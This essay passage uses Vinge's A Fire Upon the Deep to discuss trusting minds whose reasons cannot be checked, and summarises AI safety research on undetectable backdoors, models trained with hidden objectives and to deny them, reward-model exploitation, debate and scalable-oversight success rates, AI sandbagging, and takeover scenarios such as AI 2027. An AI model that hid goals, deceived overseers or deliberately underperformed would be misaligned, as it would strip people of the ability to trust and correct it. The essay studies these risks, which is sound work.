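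Woodcarver refuses to harm Greenstalk, saying the Riders have shown them nothing but courage and honesty. Most readers will agree with her, but many of them will have just cheered for the surge. They need some principle other than the number of lives to explain why the two cases differ.

### Side effects and means

The doctrine of double effect might supply one. Philosophers usually trace it to Thomas Aquinas, who discusses killing in self-defence in his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*. He argues that one act can have two effects, only one of which the person intends. Someone who defends himself may intend to save his own life and not to kill the attacker. Later Catholic moralists turned the idea into four conditions:

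- The act must not be wrong in itself.
- The person must intend only the good effect.
- The bad effect must not be the means to the good one.
- There must be a serious enough reason for allowing the bad effect.

Killing Greenstalk would break the third condition, because her death is what would remove the danger. The surge is easier to justify, because moving a Zone boundary isn't wrong in itself and Pham wants to stop the Blight, not harm its neighbours. Their deaths do nothing to help him, since the surge would have worked just as well if all the space between Tines' World and the Blight had been empty.

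It doesn't follow that the surge was permissible. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), Philippa Foot imagined a hospital that could save five patients by making a certain gas, but making it would release deadly fumes into the room of a sixth patient, who can't be moved. The sixth patient's death would be a side effect, and making the gas would save more people than it killed. Foot still thought it would be wrong because, in her view, our duty not to injure people is stronger than our duty to aid them.

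The peoples of the Low Beyond are much like the sixth patient. The Blight might never have troubled them, and the surge killed many of them to save others. The comparison fits the civilizations at the Top less well, because the Blight was coming for them anyway, as if the sixth patient had the same disease as the other five. Someone in that position could reasonably prefer a good chance of surviving in the Slowness to probable enslavement.

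Nobody could ask the people the surge would affect. Pham had less than two days, and soon only minutes, and any question he put to the Net would also have reached the Blight. Even the crews from Sjandra Kei, who chose to fight, had been told only that the ship was after something that could hurt the Blight. We can guess what the threatened peoples might have said, but guessing is a poor substitute for asking, and it doesn't help at all with those who weren't threatened.

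The last of the four conditions is a test of proportionality. Aquinas applies a version of it when he says that a man who uses more violence than he needs in self-defence acts wrongly, even if he had a right to defend himself. Later writers also weigh the good an act does against its harm. An act can pass one test and fail the other, as when the smallest force that will stop a thief is still deadly.

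The surge may have been no larger than necessary, since it had to reach the Transcend. But if it went much farther than it needed to, either upward or sideways, it killed people needlessly, and Pham had no way to measure it. The surge was probably justified if the Blight would otherwise have lasted, and the prologue is good evidence that it would have. Using the surge against a perversion that would have lost interest within ten years would have been one of the worst crimes in the history of the galaxy. Even if the surge was justified, the peoples of the lower regions have a strong complaint, because they suffered the most for other people's safety.

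### The Disaster Study Group

Some survivors judge the Countermeasure more harshly. *The Children of the Sky* is set mostly ten years after the battle on Tines' World. Ravna has been waking the refugee children and using the archives of the *Out of Band II* to advance the planet's technology, so that it can defend itself when the Blight's fleet arrives. The Disaster Study Group, a faction of the children who are now grown or nearly so, believes that the fleet is coming to rescue them and that the Countermeasure, which destroyed countless civilizations, was the real evil.

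The group's members have understandable reasons for resenting Ravna's plan. In a 2011 Publishers Weekly interview, *After Singularity, Chop Wood, Carry Water*, Vinge pointed out that the children come from a more advanced civilization than hers and are now stuck in a much more primitive place. "How do you prove yourself in that situation?" he asked. They also slept through the crisis, having gone into the cold boxes while their parents were still at the High Lab. They woke to hear that their home was gone, their would-be rescuers were monsters, and the woman in charge had helped strand them.

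They are right about the destruction, and Ravna had privately feared much the same in the epilogue. They are also right that she can't show them what happened to Straumli Realm or prove that the surge reached the Blight. Most of what they know about the war comes from her, her ship, and the few others who lived through it.

Ravna has the stronger evidence about the Blight. She was at Relay when it killed Old One, and she saw it turn Greenstalk against her friends. Johanna and Jefri can testify that their parents fled the Lab in fear. Readers also know from the prologue that the Blight killed everyone who remained at the High Lab as soon as it had no more use for them. Those were the children's parents, teachers and neighbours, the people most likely to have sent a rescue party.

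The group's leader, Nevil Storherte, gives people more reasons to distrust it. He wins over most of the children, takes control of the ship from Ravna, and turns out to have been secretly allied with the Tines behind a series of kidnappings. His scheming doesn't make his account of the Blight false. Even after he is exposed, nearly half the children leave with him to found a settlement, Best Hope.

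The group argues both that the Blight was innocent and that the surge was wrong, but someone could accept that the Blight was a murderer and still think the surge was wrong, perhaps for Foot's reason. Ravna would find that position much harder to answer. The Blight's innocence is the one part of the group's argument that the evidence clearly contradicts.

### Whether the protection lasts

At the end of chapter 41, the narrator says the new Slowness is as deep as Old Earth's "and as permanent". Ravna's instrument readings in the epilogue seem to support this. They show no variation in the Zone at all, and she compares its steadiness to the roots of mountains.

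She turns out to be wrong in the sequel, when the boundaries shift and Tines' World is back in the Beyond for a few minutes. The fleet, which had been thirty light-years away for the past decade, closes to within about twenty. If the shift lasted five minutes, the ships averaged around 120 light-years per hour, faster than any normal travel in the Middle Beyond. Two more shifts like it would bring them to the planet.

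The fleet may not need the help. In the epilogue Ravna calculated that it would take a few thousand years to arrive with the engines it had, but less than fifty with ramscoops. By the time of the sequel she assumes that the fleet is building ramscoops. At ramscoop speed, twenty light-years would take little more than thirty years. Vinge saw a possible opening for this in July 1991, when he noted that the godshatter's concern with destroying the ramscoop ships probably meant that something on Tines' World could still help the Blight, even after the great surge.

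All this concerns the fleet. The sequel doesn't establish whether the Blight itself survived, so SF Encyclopedia goes further than the sequel when it describes the Blight as continuing to destroy all sentient cultures in its path. The sequel never leaves Tines' World, and the only part of the Blight that threatens anyone in it is the stranded fleet. A later book could have settled the question, and Vinge had warned in his introduction to the annotated edition that sequels might contradict his notes, but he died in 2024 without publishing another novel in the series.

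Ravna does not learn about the shift. Bili Yngva, Nevil's deputy, sees it on the ship's sensors while Nevil's faction controls the ship. When the book ends, Ravna still believes the fleet is thirty light-years away.

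## Trusting an ally whose reasons cannot be checked

Ravna can't prove to the Disaster Study Group that the surge was necessary, and on the voyage she too had to trust what she couldn't check. She and her companions crossed twenty-one thousand light-years on the word of a Power that died mid-sentence. Near the end of the trip, an officer from her home civilization led his people into a battle whose purpose nobody could explain to him. The advice was good both times. But the Skroderiders had also trusted a stranger long before, and that trust gave the Blight a way to control all of them.

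People usually trust advice on one of four grounds. They may understand the reasons for it, as a patient does when the surgeon points to the break on the X-ray. They may not follow the reasons but know what the adviser wants to achieve. They may rely on the adviser's record. Or they may share an enemy with the adviser, so that bad advice would hurt the adviser too.

The strongest ground for trusting advice is understanding the reasons for it, because a sound argument stays sound even when a liar makes it. Anyone who relies instead on an adviser's goals, record or enemies has to judge the adviser correctly, and a much cleverer adviser is well placed to mislead them.

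### Vinge's principle

Vinge ran into this problem early in his career, when he tried to write a story about a human with greatly amplified intelligence. By his account, the editor John W. Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author would have to be as clever as such a character to work out everything it would do.

AI researchers have turned this into a principle about prediction and named it after Vinge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, illustrates the idea with chess in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). Suppose you are watching Garry Kasparov play an amateur. If you could predict all of Kasparov's moves, you could play as well as he does, so you probably can't predict them. You can still be very confident that he will win, because you know he is trying to.

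That last condition matters because if Kasparov had secretly agreed to lose, his skill would make him almost certain to lose, and you would understand his moves no better. Someone who knows how capable an ally is, but not what it wants, can conclude only that it will probably get what it wants, and even that assumes no equally strong opponent is in the way. Kasparov lost a match to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and Old One died despite trying to stay alive.

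Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, applied the principle to an AI system that designs its own successor. They discuss an idealized agent that acts only after proving, in some formal system *T*, that its action will achieve its goal. Suppose it wants to build a smarter agent that follows the same rule. It can't foresee what the new agent will do, but it knows that the new agent will do only what *T* proves to be good. To approve the design, it needs a general assurance about every statement φ:

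If *T* proves φ, then φ is true.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this. If *T* can prove that sentence for a particular φ, then *T* can already prove φ itself. A system that proved the sentence for every φ would therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. A consistent *T* can't do this, so the agent can approve only successors that reason in a weaker system. An agent trying to improve itself would thus become more limited in its reasoning with each generation.

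Fallenstein and Soares review several ways around the obstacle, none of them complete. Some let an agent trust a successor as strong as itself but run into the procrastination paradox. An agent that has to press a button at some point can put it off because it has proved that its successor will press it. Each successor can do the same, so nobody ever presses the button.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, made progress by using probabilities in place of proofs. Its algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved, and in the long run it learns to trust its own later judgement. Roughly, if it learns that its future self will assign a claim a probability of at least 90 percent, it assigns the claim at least that probability now. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, still listed trust in a more capable successor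 as an open problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which produced most of this work, announced in January 2024 that it would prioritize policy and communication over its technical research.

The agents in these papers choose their successor's goal and can read its design. Nobody in the novel has either advantage, and Ravna has only Old One's word for what it wants.

### Acting on a dying Power's word

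Three hours after the *Out of Band II* escapes from Relay, Ravna and Blueshell argue about where to go (chapter 16). Ten thousand ships are fleeing, and the nearest refuge, a pleasant civilization called High Point, is about a hundred hours away. Blueshell wants to leave her there, or find a cargo and take her home to Sjandra Kei. He says the rescue contract is void because nobody is left to pay the balance.

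Ravna says the contract still stands, and that the Blight killed a Power that day and might destroy even the Skroderiders, who have lasted longer than most races do. Greenstalk asks if they might find something at the Bottom that could harm such an enemy. Ravna says they might, and that Old One thought so too. The two Riders confer for almost five minutes before Blueshell agrees to this one quest but no others.

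None of them understood Old One's reasons, because it gave none, and they knew little of its goals beyond what it had said about vengeance. It had fatally misjudged the Blight, but its warnings on the beach had saved Ravna's life.

Those warnings are good evidence that Old One knew what was happening at Relay, but weaker evidence that it knew what was aboard a freighter it had never seen. Ravna and Old One also shared an enemy, which was a better reason to believe Old One. The Blight was killing Old One, so it had nothing obvious to gain by sending Ravna somewhere useful to the Blight.

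Ravna also had other reasons to make the journey. Even if Old One was wrong about the cargo, she could still rescue Jefri. The Vrinimi Organization was also sending the ship anyway, hoping for a commercial advantage. Grondr didn't believe that the refugees' secret could hurt the Blight, and his strategy programs had reached the same conclusion. A week before the planned departure, the ship was nearly ready, and the Organization had already built fifty decoys to protect it. In his last call, Grondr pleaded with the Riders to fly the mission.

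Advice needs less support when it recommends something you already have good reason to do. They had less reason to go after the device once the Blight's fleet was following them. If Old One was wrong about what they could do with it, they might be leading the Blight to something that would make it stronger. Sandor's analysts took that possibility seriously.

### Svensndot's attack

Kjet Svensndot has less information than Ravna, and more lives depend on his decision. He is a captain with Commercial Security, the company that was supposed to defend Sjandra Kei. Its fleet carries many of the survivors, including perhaps most of the remaining Dirokimes, the oldest race there. In chapter 33, the fleet is about twelve hours from battle with the Alliance, which destroyed their worlds, when Ravna calls to ask it to attack the Blight's ships instead.

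Ravna has to reach one friendly ship without nearby enemies listening in. The Riders happen to be carrying a third of a cipher pad, a long string of random data that two parties use once to scramble their messages. Commercial Security made the pad and, through carelessness, still has a copy. The pad will keep the conversation private, but Blueshell warns that it can't show who is speaking. Svensndot has standing orders to ignore messages on compromised ciphers, but he answers.

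Ravna, on his screen, speaks the dialect of his home and looks a little like Ølvira, the woman he named his ship after, who is surely dead. He notices that the resemblance is vague. After five minutes of talking with her, he is convinced that his superiors must hear her, though an impostor would have tried to make the same impression.

His superiors, Owner Limmende and her chief of staff Jan Skrits, argue well. Skrits says that everything they have heard about the Blight has come thousands of light-years over a network famous for its lies. He calls the Blight's fleet "clearly the enemy of our enemy", since both it and Sjandra Kei have reason to fight the Alliance. Limmende says that Pham might belong to the Blight, and that if her ships destroy the other contenders, he "alone will have the prize". She offers to follow his guidance in battle if he first turns back and lets her people board.

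Boarding the ship is the most sensible check anyone proposes during the voyage. Pham can't agree to it, because turning back would give up the lead that makes the voyage worthwhile. Then the link fails, and Svensndot starts to wonder why his commanders looked several years out of date. To save bandwidth, his ship had been animating old pictures of them. The flagship should have sent new ones at the start but didn't. The flagship also has Skroderiders aboard, rescued after the fall of Sjandra Kei. Ravna tells Svensndot that the people he thinks are in charge probably no longer are, and in a note Vinge considers whether Riders control the flagship.

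If they do, the Blight was making the case for caution. That doesn't make Limmende's argument any worse, and Pham admitted that she had a point. But the Blight was also using the shared enemy as a reason for trust. The Alliance really was the fleet's enemy, but the Blight's fleet was a worse one.

Tirolle, one of Svensndot's two Dirokime officers, asks how anything done at the Bottom could hurt the Blight. Ravna explains godshatter and admits that Pham doesn't know either. She believes in it because she was there for some of it, but she doesn't know how to convince anyone else.

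The Dirokimes have heard of something similar. A hundred thousand years before humans reached Sjandra Kei, a damaged being they called Fentrollar came back to them from the Transcend. It knew things that changed their civilization, and it founded their religion and the dream habitats into which most of them later withdrew. It is the only earlier godshatter anyone mentions, and after all that time the Dirokimes, who benefited from it, still can't agree whether it was "a gift or a curse".

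Svensndot finds Ravna's story more credible because her ship sounds so strange. He reasons that anything able to destroy the Blight would be "unwholesomely weird". But a trap set by the Blight could be just as weird, so he can't tell from the strangeness which he is facing. He does better when he offers to ask friends in the fleet about the flagship, the part of Ravna's story he can check for himself.

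Svensndot's ships then attack the ships that Pham has picked out. Vinge wrote in a note that about two hundred of Svensndot's ships survive. Pham had predicted that he would know what to do: "Not why I must do it, but what." Afterwards he is bewildered by what he has ordered and withdraws from the others. A reader of Vinge's drafts, who signs as jdv, found it discouraging that nobody knew why the battle was a success.

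Ravna understands Pham's choice of ships a few days later, in the cargo hold on Tines' World, when he tells her that the surge will trap the fleet. The ships he chose were the ones with ramscoops.

Any officer could have followed the explanation that the Slow Zone was about to swallow these ships, so the ones that could still travel in it had to be destroyed. Svensndot had just lived through a surge and could have judged this without superhuman intelligence. But no one could tell him the reason, because the godshatter had given Pham its conclusion without the reasoning.

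His trust is easier to defend than it first appears, because his people were already about to give their lives fighting the Alliance and he was mainly choosing a different target. He still had to make that choice for them, and some might have preferred to kill those they knew were murderers.

### The skrodes

The skrodes allow the Riders to live among other civilizations, but the Riders never learned who gave them the skrodes or why. They knew of no enemy they shared with this benefactor. They could judge it only by the skrodes' record, which had been superb for more than a billion years.

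Chapter 28 shows that that record was worth little. At Harmonious Repose, Greenstalk drifts away through the market with two local Riders while Blueshell is haggling over a delivery. She later calls to say she has made wonderful friends and that everyone should come and stay for a day or so. Pham asks Blueshell privately whether it is really her and whether anyone is forcing her. Blueshell, who has been with her for two hundred years, answers, "It's her, and free, Sir Pham."

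One of Pham's tiny flying cameras then finds Greenstalk, now controlled by the Blight, standing silently in a row of five armed Riders, waiting to kill him. Blueshell had not been careless, because she had spoken to him in their own language and still had every trait by which he could recognize her.

If something has worked *n* times in a row and the trials are independent, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that its chance of failing is below about 3/*n*. This comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large. By this rule, the chance of trouble in the next year would seem to be below one in a thousand after three thousand quiet years, and too small to worry about after a billion.

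The rule assumes that the next trial will be like the earlier ones. While the Blight lay dormant in its archives, nothing could trigger a skrode to act against its Rider. The record contained a huge number of trials without the Blight and perhaps none with it, so *n* was close to zero for the question that mattered, which was whether skrodes were safe once the Blight was awake.

### What could have told the two gifts apart

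On the evidence available at the time, the godshatter looked much worse than the skrodes, and a careful outsider who had to accept one of these gifts would probably have chosen a skrode. Old One forced the godshatter into Pham and nearly killed him. It had no record of success, and Pham couldn't examine it. A week before reaching Tines' World, he spent three days in a trance and would not eat (chapter 33).

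One useful difference between gifts is whether the giver can still send them new orders. The Blight's fleet sends the *Out of Band II* thirty messages in the format for skrode maintenance. Pham has the ship reject them unread, then worries that it might have read them anyway, since Riders designed it. Old One could have left harmful instructions in the godshatter, but it is dead, so nobody can change them as circumstances change.

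The godshatter is also, in Pham's words, "a very narrow thing" that leaves piloting the ship and other everyday matters to him. It affects one man and ends with one task, whereas the skrodes spread through an entire race and became part of every Rider's daily thinking. If both gifts had been traps, the skrodes would have done far more damage, but that doesn't show which giver was hostile.

The Riders might not have learned more by testing their skrodes, either. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result about AI systems in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), under standard cryptographic assumptions. The maker of a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories, can give it a backdoor that makes it misbehave only when an input carries a valid digital signature. Nobody else can forge the signature, so a tester who only runs the program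 has no practical chance of finding an input that triggers the misbehavior. For some simpler kinds of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who can read the whole program.

Blueshell programs his skrode with manoeuvres for emergencies, so he has access to at least part of it. He could have practised on it for another thousand years without finding the Blight's command. The Riders might have protected themselves better by asking why an unknown benefactor would give so much and want nothing in return, and by keeping some of their people independent of the machines. Neither precaution would have exposed the trap, and the Riders understandably did not insist on them, since they were plants that had only just gained the ability to remember the previous day.

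### Suspecting Blueshell

Once Pham learns that the Blight can control Riders through their skrodes, he has good reason to fear any Rider. But he wrongly treats that danger as a reason to think the Blight already controls Blueshell.

Some of the evidence at Harmonious Repose does point to Blueshell. An explosive mine does not go off when he rolls past it, only when Pham sends a decoy near it. The armed Riders ignore him as he floats above the fight, an easy target. This would make sense if he were their accomplice, but also if they wanted him alive to convert him too. Pham aims at him and hesitates, telling himself that he is getting soft. If he fired, he would kill the only person helping him. Blueshell then dives at full power and crushes one of the attackers by dropping something heavy on it.

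He later works out for himself that Blueshell was loyal that day. In chapter 33, he tells Ravna that Blueshell knew secrets about his armour and could have warned the ambushers but didn't. This is much better evidence about Blueshell than anything known about his species, because a traitor would have warned them.

Pham still can't bring himself to rely on it. He suspects that the Blight helped design the Riders as well as their skrodes, so even a Rider without a skrode might not be safe. Blueshell privately has the same fear. Greenstalk tells Ravna that Blueshell is desperate to convince Pham the fear is false so that he can believe that himself. Blueshell has no way to check, because he wouldn't notice a hidden command in his own mind until someone used it.

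Pham says that the stakes justify his caution, and that he is acting as anyone should. But he also needs Blueshell's skill, because without it the pursuing fleets will catch them. So he requires Blueshell to explain everything without demonstrating any of it. He locks the command deck and fills the ship with security overrides that Blueshell calls boobytraps. Blueshell warns Ravna that Pham now has "the ability to destroy, but that is all".

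The workshop fire three weeks later proves him right. The ship would have had faults at that depth anyway, but the overrides make this one much worse. The crew loses the armour Pham was building for Tines' World, and the rocket drive can now accelerate the ship at only 0.4 gravities. Because of a navigation error, they arrive moving at seventy kilometres per second relative to the planet. Cancelling that speed takes about five hours, and Jefri is on the radio begging for help. Pham suspects sabotage and orders Blueshell off the deck, although he had checked Blueshell's calculations himself.

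The godshatter may be partly to blame for Pham's suspicion, though he insists that it isn't making him act this way. After the fire, the narrator explains that it had "bet too much on Pham's doing it all himself" and was now turning down his paranoia. Vinge also told himself in a note to make it clearer that the paranoia is unnatural. Pham is therefore relying on the godshatter's advice without knowing that it is altering his judgement about whose advice to take.

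In the battle for Steel's castle, Blueshell goes into burning oil to reach Jefri and Amdi, the pack of puppies who is Jefri's best friend. According to SuperSummary, he covers them with protective cloth and rolls them out through the flames. He is dead by the time his skrode stops. His sacrifice is as strong a proof of loyalty as anyone could ask for, but it comes too late to help anyone decide whether to trust him.

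Pham would have done better to separate whether the Blight could take Blueshell over from whether it had. It could take over any Rider, but it probably had not taken over Blueshell, and to do so aboard an isolated ship it would first have had to get a message to him. Rejecting the fleet's thirty messages dealt with that danger directly. The overrides treated Blueshell himself as the enemy and damaged the ship more than he ever did.

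### How far weaker judges can check stronger systems

The reason for Svensndot's attack was hard to discover but easy to follow. Much of the research on supervising advanced AI likewise depends on answers being easier to check than to find, because a person who can check an answer doesn't have to take it on trust, even if they could never have found it themselves.

*AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate and 60 percent without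 one.

Those judges lacked information, but a judge less intelligent than the debaters may face a harder problem. Joshua Engels and colleagues studied this problem directly in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), setting models of different strengths against one another in four games in which one model tries to deceive or defeat its overseer. They measured general ability on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, where a player 400 points behind expects to score about one point in eleven games.

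From the results, the researchers calculated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer, allowing for a chain of intermediate models in which each checks the next:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding the hidden traitor | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in computer code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate does much better than the other games, but the overseer would still fail almost half the time, and its chances of success fall further as the gap grows. None of these figures is reassuring for a decision like Pham's, where a single failure could be fatal.

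Debate also has a known weakness. A dishonest debater can break a claim into so many steps that the opponent knows one of them must be false but can't find which. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras address this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) by having one debater divide up the problem and the other estimate how likely each piece is to be true. They prove that the honest debater can then win without much more computing power than its opponent. The proof holds only for arguments whose conclusion doesn't change greatly when those estimates change slightly. The debaters must also not collude against the judge.

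Svensndot had listened to his own commanders and Pham in something like a debate, and "Limmende" probably had the better arguments. He learned more from the missing pictures, which he could check on his own ship. Someone who can check even a few facts for himself is much harder to fool than someone who has only the arguments to go on.

Weak-to-strong supervision doesn't ask the weaker party to judge each answer. Collin Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong models on a weaker model's answers, mistakes included, to see whether the student would learn the task or copy the mistakes. They measured the share of the gap that the student closed:

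(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (strong model's best score − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60, the student scores 75, and the same strong model scores 90 when trained on correct answers, the student has closed half the gap.

In *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Anthropic (2026) gave this problem to AI agents. Two human researchers had spent seven days on the best existing methods and closed 23 percent of the gap between two small models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97 percent after another five days. When Anthropic tried the agents' most effective method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, it found no statistically significant improvement.

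The measure also depends on knowing the correct answers. The researchers have them, so they can tell how much the student has learned. We may have none to check a system that is far more capable than we are. The Dirokimes had this problem with Fentrollar, and they still hadn't solved it after living with the results for a hundred thousand years.

Audits for hidden goals come closest to the problem of the skrodes. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a secret aim. They made up 52 biases that reward models, the programs that score an AI system's answers during training, supposedly have. They taught the model about these biases and then trained it to exploit most of them. One was a bias toward recipes that contain chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. It also began to exploit the few biases it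 hadn't been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams who did not know the secret then had three days to find it. Three could study the model's internal workings and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, the same position the Riders had been in for a billion years, and it failed.

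Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) broadened the test in *AuditBench*, building 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country, and training them not to confess when asked. An AI investigator then tried to identify each model's hidden behaviour. Its success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Models that had learned the behaviour from written documents were easier to catch than those that had learned it from example conversations, and extra training against confessing made detection harder still. Some tools that worked well by themselves gave the investigator little help, because it didn't use them effectively.

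These audits show that people can sometimes find a hidden aim before it does harm. But the auditors were looking for aims that other people had planted, in models no cleverer than their builders. The three successful teams in the 2025 study also had the training data. Nobody in the novel has anything comparable for the skrodes, whose design records, if they ever existed, would be in the Blight's archives.

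## Whether one superintelligence can be used to fight another

People who can't check a superintelligence themselves might hope that a second one will protect them from it. This seems to happen in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where a Power helps a few humans and Skroderiders beat the Blight. Some AI researchers expect something similar in reality. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told *Time* in 2024 that smarter, good AIs would take down badly behaved ones, and compared the good AIs to police and armies.

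The hope depends on five claims:

1. Only a mind of comparable ability can stop a hostile superintelligence.
2. Such a mind will exist in time.
3. It will side with people.
4. It will fight the hostile superintelligence and not bargain with it.
5. People will survive the fight.

If the first claim is false, people may not need such an ally. If it is true, the ally can save them only if the other four also hold. Suppose, for illustration, that each of those four has an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. At 90 percent each, it is about 66 percent. In both cases, the plan is less likely to work than any one of its steps.

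### Whether only a superintelligence can do it

The Blight murders at least three Powers in about a year, so having a comparable mind on one's side is not enough to defeat it. Such a mind may not be necessary either, since the Countermeasure is not a mind. But the Countermeasure needs Old One's godshatter to guide it, so the novel doesn't show people winning without superhuman help.

Old One's defeat is weak evidence about real superintelligences. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this complaint in 1996, in remarks that Michael Lorrey quoted on a mailing list. He wrote that Vinge could no more write a realistic Power than an amoeba could write a realistic human. He thought a real Power would never be "taken unaware by the Blight", and would work out what the Countermeasure was and where to find it without trying. If he is right, a real Blight would be just as hard to surprise, and one of them could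 still lose a fight between them.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that people could handle much of the defence with simpler tools. *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects most of humanity with engineered diseases in 2030 and kills almost everyone within hours. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve.

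Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt the wolves. He estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, telling people at once that they are infected could cut it threefold, and strengthening the immune system could cut it by another factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18. Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20 and says this would stop even measles. By the usual estimate, one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Dividing by 18 leaves one or fewer, so an outbreak stops growing, but dividing by 10 leaves 1.2 to 1.8, so it continues to grow. His claim therefore holds only near the top of his range, and someone might engineer a disease that spreads more easily than measles.

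Even so, an air filter has a great advantage over a guard. It doesn't have to outwit anyone, so the person who installs it can be far less intelligent than the attacker.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) replies to Buterin point by point. He agrees that armour is better where it is possible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't make everybody impossible to kill. He thinks superintelligence is a similar case, and that people might be able to live with weaker AIs that are misaligned, but not if the most powerful ones are.

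Abram Demski, in the same discussion, doubts that anyone can list the attacks to prepare for, since a superintelligence would probably find a better one. He also asks who would build the defences. In *AI 2027* the best AIs are all allied, and they could fail to build defences against themselves, or build poor ones. Buterin expects "the world's second-strongest AI" to install the sensors, lamps and filters in time. These defences reduce what people need from a superintelligent ally, but on the scenario's schedule people would still need one to install them.

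### Whether an ally will be ready

When the Blight wakes, the Transcend already has many superintelligences, called Powers, and some of them have surely heard the news. In chapter 8, hundreds of customers from the Top and the Transcend are overloading Relay with questions about Straum. Yet only Old One gives Ravna any help, and only on the day it dies. The peoples of the Beyond can't get a Power to pay attention in time. Most Powers don't care what happens below them, so they seldom threaten the Beyond, but it can't rely on them for protection.

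Real people have no ancient Powers to call on, so any AI ally would have to come out of the same few years of research as the enemy. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how far ahead the leading system is. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, Buterin explained why the same lead can be harmless or decisive. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if the growth rate itself keeps rising, the leader pulls further ahead.

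If one developer is six months ahead of another and capability doubles every six months for both, the leader is always twice as capable. The leader's advantage grows if each developer's capability is instead inversely proportional to the number of months it has left before some breakthrough. When the leader has twelve months left, its rival has eighteen, and the leader is 1.5 times as capable. With three months left it is three times as capable, and with one month left, seven times. Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, after which whoever makes the discovery can find all the other improvements before anyone catches up.

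Kokotajlo fears that a defender six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but at least one of them would still need a trustworthy AI, and he expects the extra work of making one to take more than three months. Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, thinks a six-month delay is fine, since an AI trying to take over has to build physical infrastructure, which takes years. The two men worry about different things. Six months may not be long enough to build an army of robots, but it might be long enough to think of a strategy the defender has missed, or to sabotage the defender's work.

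The leader might also get rid of its rivals before any fight. Kokotajlo imagines the leading companies buying, partnering with or crushing the others during 2028, with the help of their AIs.

LeCun wants to prevent this by spreading the technology widely. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". Buterin partly agrees, because he thinks defence is unrealistic only when one party gets very far ahead. But he does not want to speed up the most advanced research just because somebody publishes the results. Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that opposing open-source AI has become riskier. Spreading the technology would create more possible defenders, but it would also let more people wake something like the Blight.

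Even if an attacking AI has no lead, a defence isn't guaranteed, because somebody has to want it and pay for it. Yudkowsky asks in the same discussion why, if defensive AI naturally keeps pace, nobody had already built one to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots had encouraged. He also notes that even after Covid-19, governments did not shut down the laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous.

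Buterin concedes that getting everyone to use a defensive AI would be very hard. He would settle for giving one to the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions, so that each has a slightly less capable AI advising them when a superhuman one tries to persuade them. Kokotajlo likes the idea but thinks no such adviser would be available in *AI 2027*, because the only AIs close enough in ability would belong to a Chinese company that had raced just as hard, and they would be misaligned too.

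### Whether it will take people's side

Old One's goodwill was doubtful, and if real superintelligences were no more dependable, having several of them would be little comfort.

LeCun has long thought that making AI safe is ordinary engineering. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a not entirely serious Facebook post in which LeCun writes that robots could take over the world only through "many stupid engineering mistakes" and a complete disregard for safety. He compares this to building a car with no brakes and a thousand-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. Elsewhere he has argued that intelligence and the wish to dominate are separate, so people need not give an AI both.

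In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dispute the comparison with engineering. AI developers don't design their system's aims the way carmakers design brakes. They train a very large network until it behaves well, and it may end up with aims they never intended and cannot see. On this view, a second superintelligence built by the same methods would be a second enemy. LeCun may be right that intelligence doesn't have to come with a desire for power, but an AI that wants almost anything else could still find people in its way. The argument for using it as a guard works only if it cares about them.

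People would also have to notice if their defender was failing on purpose. Davidson suggests that employees who want to survive could ask their AI for the fifty most promising defensive technologies and have human experts draw up a separate list. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it to do better.

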